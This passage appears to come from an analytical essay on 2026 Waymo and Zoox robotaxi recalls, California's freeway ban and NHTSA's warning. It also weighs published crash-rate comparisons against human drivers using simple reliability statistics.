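According to the recall report, Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, nine days after the first installations. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the return to July, possibly because passenger rides resumed later than the first vehicles' return to freeways. The recall report does not state how many closures the new software had handled in testing. By the 3/p rule, about 300 independent closures without an error would have supported a failure rate below 1%.

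The April measures had not prevented the May incursions, and in June Koopman wrote in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that the episode called into question how the company validates quick fixes. He asked why Waymo had not issued recalls when it first made such fixes, and whether the problem might be a side effect of a switch to end-to-end machine learning, in which one network learns the whole task from sensor data to driving. The recall report does not answer the second question.

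#### The autumn incursions and California's ban

The vehicles entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report in Tiền Phong on Waymo's later recall filings, lists eight cases between 1 October and 6 November in which vehicles misjudged lanes closed by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. On 6 November, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its vehicles could operate, to keep them away from freeway closures. Three more vehicles drove into a coned-off work area on 9 November, and Waymo added more restrictions over the next two days.

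On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on the state's freeways, saying they "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The DMV pointed to three vehicles that had entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and one that had tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

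The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates those incidents to 5 and 6 November, so the three vehicles near Burlingame seem to be different from the three that Waymo reported for 9 November.

The ban will last until Waymo provides evidence that its corrections work and that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV stressed that the incursions had recurred "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to WOKV's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo replied that there had been no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets.

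On 19 November, Waymo filed a second recall for closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. The company was still working on the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. On 25 November, Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reported that the freeway service was still suspended.

Waymo reported 13 incursions in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, before the June update, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, after it. These counts do not show whether the update worked, because by the autumn the fleet had grown and freeway service had expanded to Miami in May and Austin in September. The autumn count also includes lanes that patrol cars had closed. If the vehicles drove twice as many freeway miles in the autumn, the rate per mile fell by more than half. Nobody outside the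 company can calculate the change without the mileage and the number of closures the vehicles passed correctly.

The exact change in the rate of incursions hardly matters for the DMV's decision. Even if a remedy halves that rate, some vehicles will still drive at speed towards road workers, and a growing fleet can bring the number of incursions back up.

### Hazards that the vehicle had recognised

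Better classification would not have prevented the incident behind Waymo's flood recall. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle in San Antonio approached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross "and proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo said the defect was that its vehicles might slow down but not stop for such water on faster roads.

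A vehicle that slows down has more time to gather evidence, but it must still stop if the doubt remains. Under the penalties in the earlier example of Chow's rule (100 units for an error and 5 for an unnecessary stop), it should stop whenever the probability of deep water exceeds 5%. The recall report does not state the probability that the software calculated or the distance at which it detected the water.

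Waymo filed the recall for 3,791 vehicles on 6 May. As an interim remedy, it had already used weather controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from fast roads that might flood. These measures change the operational profile in the reliability calculation, but not the software.

Such a restriction can work immediately, but only if someone knows in advance where the hazard will be. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and vehicles that had driven into flooded areas, according to SFist (2026). The 6 November freeway restriction had the same weakness, because a company can obtain a list of planned closures but police can also close a lane without notice.

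Waymo's other November recall followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. A Waymo vehicle recognised the officer's signal to stop and stopped, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the intersection looked clear, the vehicle drove on without a signal to proceed and collided with a car that emerged from behind an obstruction. Waymo found that its software did not reliably retain an officer's instruction while the officer was out of sight, Tiền Phong reports.

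Uber's software in Tempe also discarded earlier information about a person, deleting her past positions when it gave her a new label. In the present case, the system lost an instruction when its view was obstructed. A classifier that labels each frame perfectly would not prevent either error, because the missing information is in earlier frames.

Waymo began installing a correction in mid-September, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, and finished on 6 November, 26 weeks after the crash. The company identified no other collision with this cause. The vehicles in the school-bus recall had likewise recognised the buses and then moved off too early.

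### Smoke, chains and a towed truck

The Zoox recall comes closer to a failure of perception. On 20 June 2026, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no cones around it yet. The vehicle entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee then guided it backwards, and firefighters blocked two of the three lanes with cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes this sequence.

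Zoox described the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke in certain situations. The company said its 15 July update "enhances existing capability" to do so, so the software already had some means of detecting smoke. By this description, smoke was a known hazard that the system missed, but the description is too short to rule out that this smoke looked unlike anything in the training data.

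Smoke can also be both an unseen class and a change in conditions, because a vehicle should detect and avoid it, and it changes how everything behind it looks. A monitor that classifies smoke as bad weather might recommend driving on slowly, which is the wrong response at the edge of a fire.

Zoox reported that this was the only event of its kind in its fleet, and it recalled all 105 vehicles that had run the software. We can infer little about the failure rate from one event, because Zoox did not report how often its vehicles had encountered heavy smoke. If they had encountered it only three times, the failure rate would be one in three.

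KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* reports that Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 after 16 minor collisions with gates, chains and other obstacles between 2022 and 2024. The vehicles' classifier might have lacked classes for some of these obstacles. NHTSA had opened an investigation that included collisions with "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid".

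A chain across a driveway may well belong to an unseen class. It is also so thin that few lidar points hit it, so the vehicle may have detected nothing to classify. The public accounts do not show whether the vehicle misclassified the chain or failed to detect it.

Two recalls in 2024 show that a crash can suggest the wrong cause. One followed a crash in Phoenix, where a Waymo vehicle hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo explained in its recall filing that the software had assigned the pole a low damage score, although the crash looks like a failure to see the pole. In the harm calculation, this means the software had underestimated c(x), the harm that an error would cause.

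The other recall followed two collisions in Arizona. According to Waymo's February 2024 account, two of its cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle across two lanes, and Waymo's software mispredicted the pickup's movement. Tow trucks and pickups are familiar classes, but the combination moved in a way that would not be expected from either class alone.

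### A packing robot in South Korea

Outside road traffic, official accounts with this much detail are rare. One well-reported death occurred in November 2023 at a plant in South Gyeongsang, South Korea, where a robot lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets. A robotics company employee was checking the robot's sensors before a test run, which the plant had postponed by two days because of a sensor problem. The robot's arm seized him and pressed him against the conveyor belt. BBC News, citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that the robot had mistaken him for a box (*Man crushed to death by robot in South Korea*, 2023).

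If this is right, the accident is a simple example of an input that belongs to none of the machine's classes. A robot that can distinguish only a box from no box will handle anything in the right place as a box. But "mistaken" may suggest more intelligence than the machine had. Many packing robots respond to a sensor that detects only that something is present, and the news report does not mention a trained classifier. Factories usually protect people with a fence or light curtain that cuts the power when someone comes near, without needing to identify the person. Public roads cannot offer this kind of fallback.

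### Why frequency matters to a regulator

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a pattern over several months in which such vehicles drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases.'" He called the inability to detect and respond to them a "functional insufficiency", the ISO 21448 term for an inadequacy in a system where no part has broken.

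The previous autumn, Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, had excused the first known school-bus violation as an "edge case" for a robotaxi, Baron reports. Within weeks, more than twenty violations were known.

The more often vehicles encounter unfamiliar scenes, the more harm a given error rate causes. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, according to CBS News. If one trip in 10,000 passes an emergency scene and the vehicles mishandle 5% of these scenes, the fleet makes about 130 such errors a year. If only one trip in a million passes an emergency scene, the same error rate leads to between one and two errors a year.

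How often a hazard occurs also determines how much a developer can be expected to know about it. If one trip in 10,000 passes an emergency scene, the fleet passes 50 a week and would need six weeks to collect the 300 error-free encounters that support a failure rate below 1%. If only one trip in a million does, it would need more than 11 years. A developer can reasonably say it lacks data on a hazard that its fleet meets once a fortnight, but not on one that it meets every day.

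The same reasoning applies to an unseen class that appears every day, because the developer has a strong reason to add it and the examples needed to do so.

NHTSA asked the developers to meet with it by the end of July and present their solutions. It has also begun work on performance standards for automated vehicles, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. The letter sets no numerical limit on failures and gives no estimate of how often vehicles handled emergency scenes correctly.

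### Comparisons with human crash rates

Robotaxi companies answer such criticism by citing their crash rates. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports Waymo's claim that it has 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers. Such claims rest on published comparisons, which deserve closer attention.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, counted the crashes Waymo had reported to NHTSA up to January 2025 and divided the counts by the miles its vehicles had driven with no one behind the wheel. They calculated the human rate from police crash records and traffic volumes, matched to the same places, road types and vehicle types. Matching matters because a city street has more crashes per mile than a rural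 highway.

Waymo's vehicles had significantly fewer crashes with any injury, with an airbag deployment or with a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with injuries were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Kusano and colleagues found that Waymo did not do significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types they compared.

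Insurance claims avoid some weaknesses of police records, which miss many minor crashes. Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* Waymo had nine property damage claims, where human drivers would have had about 78, and two bodily injury claims instead of about 26. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap in injury claims, even though two is a small number. If the true rate would produce more than 6.3 injury claims on average, two or fewer would occur less than 5% of the time.

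Both studies have authors employed by Waymo, which also supplied the mileage. The crash reports are public, but the company's involvement is a reason for independent replication. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, in which Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. Accidents involving its vehicles in Los Angeles had still tripled in a year as the fleet grew. Comparing Waymo with human drivers requires the crash rate, even though the total number of crashes is what the city's residents experience.

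These statistics have an advantage over experiments with detectors because they include whatever unseen classes the vehicles met, at their natural frequency, and the effects of the fallbacks and human help that kept mistakes from becoming crashes. If unseen classes had often caused injuries on the streets where Waymo operated, the total would have been noticeably higher. The results are good evidence that a whole vehicle can be safer than its classifier alone.

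The crash statistics do not isolate the effect of unseen classes. The 11 crash types describe who collided and how, such as a single vehicle or a vehicle and a cyclist, but not whether the software was trained on that class of object. A large reduction in collisions at intersections could hide an increase in collisions with obstacles from unseen classes, as long as those collisions remained rare.

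The main comparison also covers surface streets only, so it does not measure the safety of the freeway service that began in November 2025. Its 56.7 million miles are also too few to show whether the rate of fatal crashes is below the human rate of roughly one per 100 million miles. Showing that would take 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

The 11 incursions in the autumn do not count toward the crash rate, because no vehicle hit anything. At that pace, the fleet would enter about 100 closed freeway lanes a year. If one incursion in 1,000 killed a road worker, the expected number of deaths would be 0.1 a year. Human drivers would have about one fatal crash in 100 million miles, so a fleet that drove that distance each year and was otherwise much safer could cause these deaths and still have fewer deaths in total than human drivers.

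That calculation supports Waymo's claim about overall safety, but it does not resolve California's objection. Passengers get a safer trip, while road workers bear a new risk that an attentive driver would not impose on them. Koopman and Widen want to rule out this shift in risk even when overall safety improves. Their condition requires a separate count of incursions per closure passed, which neither the crash comparisons nor the recall reports contain.
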